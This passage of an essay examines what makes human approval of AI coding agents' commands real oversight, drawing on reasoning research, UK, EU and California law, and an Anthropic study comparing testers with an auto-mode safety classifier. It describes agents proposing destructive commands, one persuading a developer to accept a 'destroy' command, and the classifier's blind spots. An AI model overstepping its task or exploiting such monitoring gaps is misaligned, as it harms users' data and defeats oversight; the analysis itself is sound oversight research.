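If the model is right, the content of the prompt largely determines whether the reviewer deliberates, because something has to provoke a second reaction. De Neys accepts that an instruction or a surprise can also start deliberation from outside, but his model doesn't yet explain how.

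In another commentary, Maryna Kołeczek and Maciej Sekerdej object that De Neys's mechanism fails on new problems whose correct answer requires a calculation. If the prices of the bat and the ball change, somebody has to redo the sum before the right answer can compete with the tempting one. The original cleanup prompt is such a case because the developer has one strong intuition and no competing one. De Neys replies to several critics that he set out to explain how people can switch successfully, and that he doesn't claim they always will. That is a fair defence of the model, but a standard is meant to cover the occasions when reviewers fail to switch.

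The formula is also unsettled. De Neys calls it probably an oversimplification and speculates that clashes between strong intuitions might count for more, so that U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂. Taken literally, the two versions give opposite results for a reviewer who has no intuition at all. With both strengths at zero, the first formula gives U = 1, so the reviewer deliberates, while the second gives U = 0, so the reviewer doesn't. Anyone writing rules for novice reviewers would want to know whether a novice deliberates about an unfamiliar command.

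Melnikoff and Bargh think theorists created the puzzle by assuming two systems. They prefer accounts such as a 2018 model by Falk Lieder and colleagues, in which people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in a given kind of situation. The model has no switch between systems, so it avoids the circularity. Applied to approval prompts, it suggests that a reviewer who keeps checking and finding nothing wrong will learn to check less.

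### One process or two

These arguments reflect an older dispute about whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, which De Neys (2021) reviewed in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*. Dual-process theorists have traditionally claimed that the two are different kinds of process, while single-process theorists think that people use one process at different intensities.

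Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, see little justification for keeping the dual-process distinction. They would treat a reasoning problem like the choice of a new car, where the buyer weighs the price, the power source and the maker's reputation. In the models they favour, evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold, and the person chooses it. They suggest that believable conclusions attract people because they start closer to the threshold, and that time pressure affects choices because people move the threshold. In these terms, a developer who trusts the agent would start close to the threshold for "approve" and need little further evidence to reach it.

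Richard Shiffrin, Walter Schneider and Gordon Logan defend the distinction in their commentary. They grant that any two-way division of human thinking is crude, but they consider this one fundamental and well supported. For example, damage to the brain's right parietal cortex can severely impair controlled processing while sparing automatic processing. *The Deliberation Taboo*, a preprint, makes the broader complaint that cognitive science has concentrated on operations people can automate and lost sight of deliberate thought as a distinctive feature of the human mind.

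Some of the evidence that Shiffrin and his colleagues cite bears directly on approval prompts. In experiments in the 1970s, Schneider and Shiffrin had people search displays for particular targets. When the same items were targets every time, the search gradually became automatic, until a target drew attention to itself. When an item could be a target on one trial and a distraction on the next, practice didn't have this effect, and people went on checking items one by one. Similarly, a command such as Wu and colleagues' `make clean && make` can be harmless one time and harmful another, so practice can't teach anyone a reliable reaction to it. If it is harmless nine times out of ten, practice may instead teach people to approve it.

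In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested the one-process view directly by having 128 people choose the better of two stocks 60 times. For each choice, a table showed four experts' forecasts and how often each expert had been right in the past. The researchers told 67 of the participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to reflect and take their time.

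The instructions worked. The average decision took 5.6 seconds in the first group and 9.2 seconds in the second, and the second group described their decisions as more conscious. They also chose better, picking the stock that probability theory favoured 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the first group.

Forst and Glöckner then looked for the model that best fitted each person's choices, decision times and confidence. In one type of model, the forecasts and the options strengthen or weaken one another in a network until they form a consistent picture, and much of this happens automatically. In other models, people apply rules in steps, such as following the most reliable expert whose forecasts differ between the stocks. If deliberation were a different kind of process, the reflective group should have relied more on the step-by-step rules. The researchers detected no such shift (p =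 .288). The network model fitted 59% of all participants best, and it predicted the reflective group's choices slightly better than the intuitive group's.

That is decent evidence that, in this task, telling people to think harder doesn't make them think in a different way. It is weaker evidence about reviewing, because the participants had all the information they needed in front of them, whereas the developer has to imagine what a script will do to a database that isn't on the screen. A study of 128 people could also have missed a shift, and Forst and Glöckner say their result isn't evidence against distinct processes.

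De Neys agrees with the critics that no evidence favours a difference in kind over one of degree, and he doubts that the question can be answered or that much depends on it. He may be right that little depends on it for a standard. Drink-driving laws can draw a line on a continuous scale because police can measure blood alcohol and researchers know roughly how crash risk rises with it. A standard could draw a similar line for deliberation if somebody could measure it and knew how the catch rate rose with it, but nobody can do that yet.

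### Thinking in order to approve

Suppose that all these objections fail and that a reviewer demonstrably deliberates for ten minutes before approving a command. They might still have spent the ten minutes on the wrong thing. De Neys's *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* (2025) distinguishes four functions of deliberation, which complement one another:

- Response control includes holding back an answer that has already come to mind. The developer is about to press the key and doesn't.
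- Response generation means working out an answer that intuition hasn't supplied, as people do when they multiply 220 by 30 in steps. The developer opens the script, follows it to the settings file and works out which rows it will delete.
- Response justification means looking for an argument to support an answer. The developer reflects that the agent has been reliable all week and that the tests need a clean start.
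- Regulation presumably covers the management of effort. De Neys wrote in 2023 that people may deliberately drop one problem because another is more pressing, as the developer might with a meeting in five minutes.

Of these, only response generation would make the developer aware of the customer rows. Holding back might help a little on its own. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* proposes that a delay gives the strongest response time to fade and weaker ones time to emerge, even if the person uses no particular method of analysis. But a weaker response can emerge only if the reviewer knows something that could prompt it.

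Justification is the most troubling function of deliberation for anyone who wants to require it. A reviewer can spend the whole ten minutes collecting reasons for a first impression. This is conscious, takes time and effort, and uses working memory, so it could pass every test of deliberate thinking that psychologists have proposed. On De Neys's model, finding a good reason also ends deliberation, because it strengthens the favoured intuition and brings uncertainty below the threshold. The reviewer then approves.

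De Neys notes that people can also look for a reason and find none, which weakens the intuition and makes them think for longer. So a reviewer who tries to justify a bad approval may discover that it is bad. An AI agent makes this less likely, because it can supply a plausible reason for nearly anything it proposes, as Grigorev's agent did for the `destroy` command.

Demanding a written reason would not solve the problem. For *System 2 and Cognitive transparency* (2024), Beauvais ran three studies in which people answered some problems under time pressure and others without it, then explained each answer with no time limit. In two of the three types of problem, people were more likely to give sound explanations for correct answers they had reached without time pressure than for those they had reached under it. A standard that required a good explanation would therefore reject some correct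 quick judgements. The comparison leaves out how convincingly people explain their wrong answers, which an auditor reading the reviewers' comments would most need to know.

### What a standard could still use

Much of the practical evidence would stand even if intuition and deliberation turned out not to be two kinds of thinking, because researchers obtained it by changing people's circumstances and counting their mistakes. Constraints on thinking would still have lowered people's accuracy by ten points in the study by Lawson and his colleagues. Pilots would still have done worse with wrong advice from a computer than with none. Such findings could directly support a rule that reviewers must not be rushed, or must not review while doing another job, without any appeal to the theory.

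Mitchell and colleagues' description of the reviewer's task would also hold, at least for an unfamiliar script, where practice can't have supplied the answer. De Neys keeps exclusivity for problems like this, where no intuition offers the answer. Hayes and his co-authors could describe it as a problem where evidence takes a long time to gather. On either view, a standard could call for more time and information when an action's effects don't appear on the screen, and justify this by the task's difficulty.

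Practised judgement also retains a role, but only in what Evans and Stanovich call benign environments. Shiffrin's experiments support that limit whether or not automatic and controlled processing are separate systems.

If this case is right, a rule that counts deliberate approvals but not intuitive ones would be unjustified. If deliberation and intuition differ only in degree, there is no natural boundary between them. Even if they are two distinct kinds of thinking, the two-response experiments found that both produce correct answers. Inferring attention, effort and intention from a long pause would also be unjustified.

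Sharkey treats four failings as properties of one system and offers the other system as the cure. Without the two systems, he would need separate evidence for each failing, from people doing the job in question with the displays they actually use. His warnings about the muckrakes and the goatherd's rifle might still be right. Of his five conditions, "active cognitive participation" would be affected most, because somebody would have to specify which mental activity counts. The other four mostly concern what the operator knows, has time for and is able to do.

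Melnikoff and Bargh would have researchers ask how much time and effort people need to do well on a given type of problem, instead of asking about the two systems. That would not be hard to find out for the cleanup script. A researcher could give the script and the settings file to two groups of fifty developers, allow one group two minutes and the other ten, and count how many in each group noticed the live database.

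## The case for defining review by the reviewer's powers and circumstances

A standard for approvals can list what reviewers must have before anyone relies on them, such as the power to stop an action and the information to judge it, without mentioning kinds of thinking. An auditor can check many of these requirements without guessing how a reviewer was thinking, and the list doesn't depend on how psychologists settle their dispute. Legislators have mostly taken this approach, although their lists differ.

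### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine work from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, ask what a person needs in order to avert a risk, and arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives only a "pseudo-option".
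- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. This knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack self-control, and so may someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
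- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

On their definition, a person is an effective overseer if and only if they meet all four conditions. The first three together make a person morally responsible, hence the slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

The definition doesn't require slow thinking, and it has no counterpart to "active cognitive participation" in Sharkey's list. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision and as effective oversight. In a footnote, they concede that some readers will see only an instinctive reaction, and they suggest how to loosen the definition so that the reflex still counts.

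The developer asked to approve the cleanup command has causal power, because the script won't run if they refuse. Refusing would be a pseudo-option if the agent could then delete the same rows with a command that needs no approval. The developer's power may not last long after approval, because without a backup the rows could be lost before anyone tries to stop the script.

The developer lacks epistemic access because they don't know that the script will reach the live database, and so don't know that there is a risk to avert. Being allowed to open the script isn't enough, since the definition requires sufficient knowledge, not just the chance to acquire it.

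A developer may be able to exercise self-control at the first approval prompt of the day, but probably can't by the two hundredth. Because the test is whether a normal person could stay attentive, approval fatigue counts as a fault in the job more than in the developer.

The developer's intentions are mixed, because the developer wants the customers' data to be safe but also wants the cleanup finished. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a personnel manager who has to choose the best candidates and also guard against unfair selection.

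The approval therefore fails as oversight, mainly because the developer lacked the necessary knowledge, however hard they thought about the command. On this account, a developer without that knowledge also isn't morally responsible for deleting the rows, though they may be responsible for not opening the file. Anthropic's documentation made users responsible for checking commands whether or not the prompt gave them the means to do so. The two positions are compatible because Sterz and colleagues warn against using their moral concept as a blueprint for legal responsibility.

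Psychology enters their account later, among 16 factors that help or hinder the four conditions. They expect time pressure to reduce causal power and epistemic access, and exhaustion and automation bias to weaken every condition except causal power. Experiments on hurried or tired reviewers could therefore support a rule without anyone having to identify which kind of thinking the reviewers used. But the researchers base many of these effects on argument and acknowledge that some of the links need considerable empirical research.

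The claim that the four conditions are sufficient is close to true by definition. Someone who knows that the script will delete customer rows, wants to prevent this and can refuse will presumably refuse. It is harder to explain how a reviewer comes to know what the script will do. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. They also don't discuss how much effectiveness is enough.

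### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

Lawmakers have had to be more specific, though they weren't thinking of coding agents. Most of the relevant rules cover decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone or grant a loan. They probably wouldn't cover a developer's accidental deletion of customer records, but they are the most practical attempts so far to define real human review.

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has counted a decision as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The wording appears in the UK GDPR (the country's general data protection law) and in the part of the *Data Protection Act 2018* that covers law enforcement. If a solely automated decision has a significant effect on someone, the organisation must normally tell them about it and let them comment, contest it and have a human look at it. The law doesn't define meaningful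 involvement, but it requires anyone assessing the involvement to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't count.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, offered a fuller account in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, a human reviewer should:

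- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewers were involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. By the same reasoning, if a company let an agent delete records and inspected one deletion in twenty, the other nineteen would not have been reviewed.

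The draft specifies when a review must happen but not how long it should last. The reviewer has to act before the organisation applies the decision and while it can still be changed. An approval prompt easily meets this requirement, since the agent waits for an answer. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, comes closest to addressing duration. It advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough support to devote "appropriate time" to their work.

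When someone asks for a human to reconsider an automated decision, the ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises giving the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. The reviewer should also consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation should understand why the system didn't prefer any alternatives it considered, mainly so that the organisation can explain and defend the result. Under a comparable rule for agents, the developer would see the script, the settings file and the narrower commands that the agent had considered.

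This guidance may still change. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and in June the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described it as a draft. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### When a reviewer has the power but doesn't use it

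In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO applies its test to a case study of recruitment software. A tool rates job candidates red, amber or green and shows a manager their answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated.

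The manager seems to have had the candidates' answers, relevant training and the final choice, which is nearly everything that a list of powers and circumstances would require. The rejections failed to count as meaningful review because of what the manager did with them. The ICO's central question is whether a person exercises real influence or applies the system's result "without meaningful consideration".

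That phrase makes the standard depend on the reviewer's state of mind again. An employer could try to avoid this by checking conduct, such as whether the manager opened each candidate's answers, but a manager can open a document without reading it. So anyone who defines review by powers and circumstances must either accept a glance from a well-equipped reviewer or add a requirement about attention, which raises some of the difficulties that a rule about deliberation faces.

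The ICO's added requirement is still weaker than requiring deliberate thinking. A recruiter who read the answers and immediately recognised that a candidate lacked an essential licence would have considered the relevant facts.

Most employers whom the ICO spoke to thought they were using software to support decisions, not to make them. But the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. Self-reports of checking are therefore unreliable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Those figures don't show whether the checkers had the facts they needed or enough time to use them.

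### European Union law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the UK has relaxed its version of this rule, Article 22, while the EU has not loosened its limits in recruitment. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, quoted by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls for a thorough assessment by someone with the "authority and capability to change the decision". A 2019 ICO post concluded from both regulators' guidance that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply a system's recommendation.

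In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 in favour of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over alleged fraud. It found that the human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely by adding an employee to the decision process.

The EU's AI Act takes a different route. Instead of asking afterwards whether a decision was automated, Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph, which Sterz and colleagues quote from the 2024 text, lists what the design should enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

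- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the organisations that use such systems must also ensure that their overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. For AI built into regulated products, they were postponed to August 2028.

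A coding agent used for ordinary cleanup would not normally count as high-risk, but Article 14 is still a useful checklist for the prompt. The developer can refuse, which satisfies the fourth item. The third is harder, because correctly interpreting `python3 scripts/cleanup.py` requires knowing what is in the file. The requirement for a safe halt would be especially valuable here, because a stop button that interrupted the script halfway might leave the database with some of the customers' rows missing. A safe design would let the developer undo the whole deletion.

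Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement by comparison. A company could put a warning about the bias beside every approval button, and people would soon stop noticing it. Sterz and colleagues think this item is an odd fit among the technical ones, since overseers are also subject to many other biases, exhaustion and poor motivation. They add that Article 14 requires an understanding of the system's output but not of its input. In the cleanup example, the input includes the settings file that names the live database.

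They find the whole list loosely organised and argue that their four conditions would help courts and standards bodies decide what "effective" means. The conditions might well make omissions easier to spot, but they would not help a court decide how much a particular overseer had to know.

### California's test

California's privacy regulations include a test for human review. They apply when a business uses software to make significant decisions about people, but exempt software whose output a human reviewer properly examines. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the three requirements in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that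 analysis. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed to cover software that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. After public comments, it narrowed the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, so the definition of human involvement now determines whether a business has these duties.

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, some commenters cited automation bias and asked the agency for a stricter definition that required "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined because, in its view, a reviewer who has to analyse the output must already devote the necessary time and resources to it.

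That answer lets the task determine how much time a reviewer needs, which is partly reasonable. If analysing the cleanup script takes five minutes, a developer who had thirty seconds can't have analysed it. But somebody still has to establish that the analysis takes five minutes, and a business under pressure has an incentive to choose a lower figure. An explicit time requirement would at least have obliged businesses to consider how long review takes when they set workloads.

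Another commenter worried that the rules might cover AI agents that automate routine business tasks. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the rules apply to such tools to the extent that a business uses them to make a significant decision about a consumer. The rules would therefore cover an agent that rejects loan applications without human involvement, but not one that tidies a developer's files.

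### False assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why human oversight fails. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve common but mistaken assumptions about automated systems and the people who oversee them, and illustrates them with actual failures. The paper offers practical advice and does not claim to interpret the law.

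One of these assumptions is that operators can use their formal authority to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes. This system would have passed a legal test based only on the advisers' formal authority.

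Another assumption is that operators will want to intervene. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two disagreed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management's targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these employees lacked fitting intentions, although the fault lay largely with their employer.

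The EU's Joint Research Centre gathered more systematic evidence in experiments with 1,400 professionals in personnel and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. This suggests that even a well-informed reviewer with full authority may fail to protect people whose interests conflict with the employer's. The conflict of interest is milder in the case of the developer and the cleanup script, because the developer's company would also suffer if it lost its customers' data.

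The EDPS paper adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues but replaces the requirement that overseers have sufficient knowledge with a requirement that they have access to the relevant information. This version is much easier to audit. It is also easier to satisfy, because a developer who is free to open the script but never does would meet it.

The EDPS advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient" time for review and says the amount should vary with the task. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. Auditors should check whether operators have enough time and information to intervene, but the EDPS suggests no minimum time, even for the content moderators it describes, who have seconds to judge each item.

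A fixed minimum review time would be simple to enforce but hard to choose. Thirty seconds would be much longer than anyone needs to review a request to list the files in a folder, but far too short for an unfamiliar script of four hundred lines. A rule could set a separate minimum for each class of action, but that would require evidence about how long people need for each.

The EDPS is more tolerant of sampling than the ICO. It accepts that organisations with very large numbers of decisions may have people review a representative subset, but warns that this review usually happens after the harm has occurred. Reviewing a sample of an agent's finished edits makes sense if the developer can reverse the rest, but it can't restore rows that the agent has deleted without a backup.

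### What the rules require

The table compares the legal texts and the EDPS's advice. "Alternatives" means courses of action open to the reviewer other than approval.

| Text | Time | Information | Alternatives | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK draft guidance | Review before the decision takes effect | Understanding of the system; relevant data and factors | Changing the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
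| GDPR Article 22, with the Board's guidance | No stated amount | A thorough assessment | Changing the decision | Authority and capability to change it |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No stated amount | Understanding of the system's limits and output | Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output; stopping the system | Necessary authority, competence, training and support |
| California | Only what the analysis needs | The output and other relevant information | Changing the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
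| EDPS advice | "Appropriate and sufficient" | Relevant information, explanations and confidence scores | Overriding the decision | Freedom to override without fear of consequences |

None of them sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of reviews per hour. The one-month figure in the ICO's draft is a deadline for responding when someone exercises their rights, not a guide to how long the reviewer should spend on the case.

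The texts are most alike in their requirements for the reviewer's authority. Approval prompts already provide this authority, since a developer can nearly always refuse. The cleanup prompt falls short on information, for which the texts set fairly strict requirements. An agent that made decisions about people and displayed only the name of a script would probably not satisfy any of the texts.

The texts give the least attention to alternatives. All of them let the reviewer reject or change what the system proposes, but none requires the system to present another way of reaching the same goal. This may matter little for a loan, because the reviewer can grant or refuse it. But a developer who refuses the cleanup script still has temporary files to delete, and might approve a risky command because working out a safer one would take effort. A standard for agents could reasonably go further than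 these laws and require the agent to offer a narrower command where one exists.

### Whether such rules legitimise bad systems

The main objection to rules of this kind is that they may make matters worse. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that people often can't do the oversight the policies call for. Sterz and colleagues summarise critics such as Green as pointing out that people accept wrong outputs from machines and also override correct ones. Remedies such as training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it can legitimise a flawed system. Green therefore wants evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to do so.

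A company might release an agent that it knows sometimes proposes destructive commands, because a developer has to approve each one. The approval requirement might reassure customers and lead the company to put less effort into making the agent safer. If the agent then deletes a database, the log will record the developer's approval, and the company can blame the developer. The EDPS warns that organisations may use oversight to justify deploying defective systems and may then treat the overseer as a scapegoat.

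The UK and California rules also give businesses a legal incentive to claim meaningful human involvement, because it exempts a decision from the special duties for automated decisions. An employer whose managers barely look at rejected candidates can tell itself that the candidates have no right to contest an automated decision, because a human made it. Commenters in California raised much the same concern, and said that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's law on hiring algorithms.

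Sterz and colleagues reply that critics shouldn't dismiss oversight before establishing what would make it effective. They cite cases where operators caught a machine's errors, and research into the circumstances that help them do so. Their definition can also be used to reject review that exists in name only. If the developer had no way of knowing what the cleanup script would do, the company can't count the approval as a safeguard, and has to improve the prompt or protect the data by other means.

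This answers part of the objection, because a clear list of conditions makes some false claims of oversight easier to expose, as the ICO showed with the recruiters. But it does not meet Green's demand for evidence, because an organisation can meet every condition an inspector can check and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The EDPS moves towards his position when it recommends that audits measure how far operators depend on the system. It cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that such a figure could reflect either justified trust or a lack of independent judgement.

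The paper also presents legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for what he calls institutionalised distrust. Organisations would have to justify using an automated system, rotate the people who supervise it, and publish the results of tests of their human oversight. These measures assume that overseers will sometimes be biased or careless, and they make it harder for an organisation to treat the presence of a human reviewer as sufficient oversight.

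The conditions are therefore more useful for rejecting a review than for certifying one. An auditor who sees that the prompt shows only `python3 scripts/cleanup.py`, with no way to open the script, can reject the review without testing any developers. A prompt that listed the affected tables and offered a narrower command would pass the same inspection, but the auditor wouldn't know how many developers read the list.

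## The case for judging review by the errors it catches

According to the fourth position, an approval counts as oversight only if the same reviewer, in the same circumstances, would have stopped a bad action. It doesn't matter whether the reviewer would have refused after long thought, at a practised glance or by a rule of thumb. A tester can measure how many developers would refuse a harmful command by proposing some and counting the refusals.

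Suppose two developers each approve a cleanup script that deletes only temporary files. The first opened the script and would have refused if it had deleted customers' rows. The second read only the command and would have approved it either way, so the second review was not a safeguard, even though both developers made the right decision.

Nobody can observe what a reviewer would have done in another case, so testers have to estimate it from the catch rate over many prompts. Ben Green's demand for evidence that people can oversee a particular system points towards this kind of test. So does Anthropic's decision to change the default in Claude Code after comparing how many dangerous commands people and a classifier stopped. (A classifier is a model that sorts things into categories, here actions to allow and actions to block.)

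### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but nobody told them which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt ran nothing harmful. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved, and Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

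The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both stopped (937 − 800, or 143 − 6) and 110 that neither stopped (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
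| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command by refusing it, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone.

People add the most to a classifier when they catch what it misses, but these testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

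The testers' catch rate also fell as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but it can't account for most of the misses, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

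### How far the result reaches

The testers were not working on their own code, and they had nothing to lose. Someone who approves the deletion of a database in a test environment may reasonably assume that nobody needs it. A developer whose own customers' data is in the database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so it isn't clear how far 13.6% is from the true figure, or in which direction.

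The post gives no response times. The 143 testers who refused may have taken longer than the others, or they may have recognised the danger at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether deliberation would have helped. The post also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while `python3 scripts/cleanup.py` does not look dangerous. A reviewer who approves an obviously destructive command is unlikely to do better with a disguised one, so the human catch rate for cases like the cleanup script may be even lower, and the classifier's may be lower too.

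Anthropic was choosing a default for its own product and had commercial reasons to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Commenting on his weblog the day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison was persuaded that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the harmful actions would still go through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The participants are described as developers in the caption of a chart he reproduced but as testers in the text, so it is unclear how much experience they had with such commands.

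These weaknesses affect the exact figure more than the comparison. Even if developers working on their own projects were four times as good as the testers, they would catch only 54% of the commands. But the testers saw one kind of prompt, at the rate the agent produced them, and a different prompt or a lighter load might change the result. The half-point that people added to the classifier has the same limitation, because someone who saw only a few pre-screened commands a day might check them more carefully, or might trust the screening and check them less.

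### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but an approval rate can't prove it, as the EDPS acknowledged about the police officers who used VioGén. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, which is more than real users approve.

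Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond when Claude Code presents a plan of the steps it intends to take. Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer something else, without having found anything dangerous in it. A developer might want the tests cleaned up later, for example, or with a different tool. To compare scrutiny, somebody would have to put the same harmful step into a plan and into a permission prompt, and count how many people objected to each.

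Many users have also set Claude Code to prompt them less often. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A common type of rule allows anything that starts with `python`, and would have let the cleanup script run without a prompt. Auto mode disables the broadest of these rules, so it checks commands that would otherwise have run unchecked.

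Anthropic also looked at harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work with real consequences. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in one mode than in the other.

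### How the automatic check works

Auto mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can usually reverse. The classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands. According to Anthropic, it first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that blocks uncertain cases, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

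The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't. Grigorev did see his agent's explanations, and they persuaded him to accept the `destroy` command.

Anthropic tested the two stages on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The quick filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in exchange for fewer needless blocks, which the second stage reduced from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff.

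The cleanup script would be a hard case for this design. The classifier processes a script's contents if the agent wrote the script during the session, but this script was already in the project, and the classifier's input excludes the contents of files the agent reads. The input would include the developer's request to delete the temporary files and the agent's proposed command, `python3 scripts/cleanup.py`, which is about as much as the developer knew. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context for some commands, such as whether a code repository contains unsaved work, but that wouldn't identify the database.

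The same post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand. Nobody has published a catch rate for such reviewers, and the experiment with the 1,053 testers measured what reviewers did regardless of how careful they were.

### When more requests make review worse

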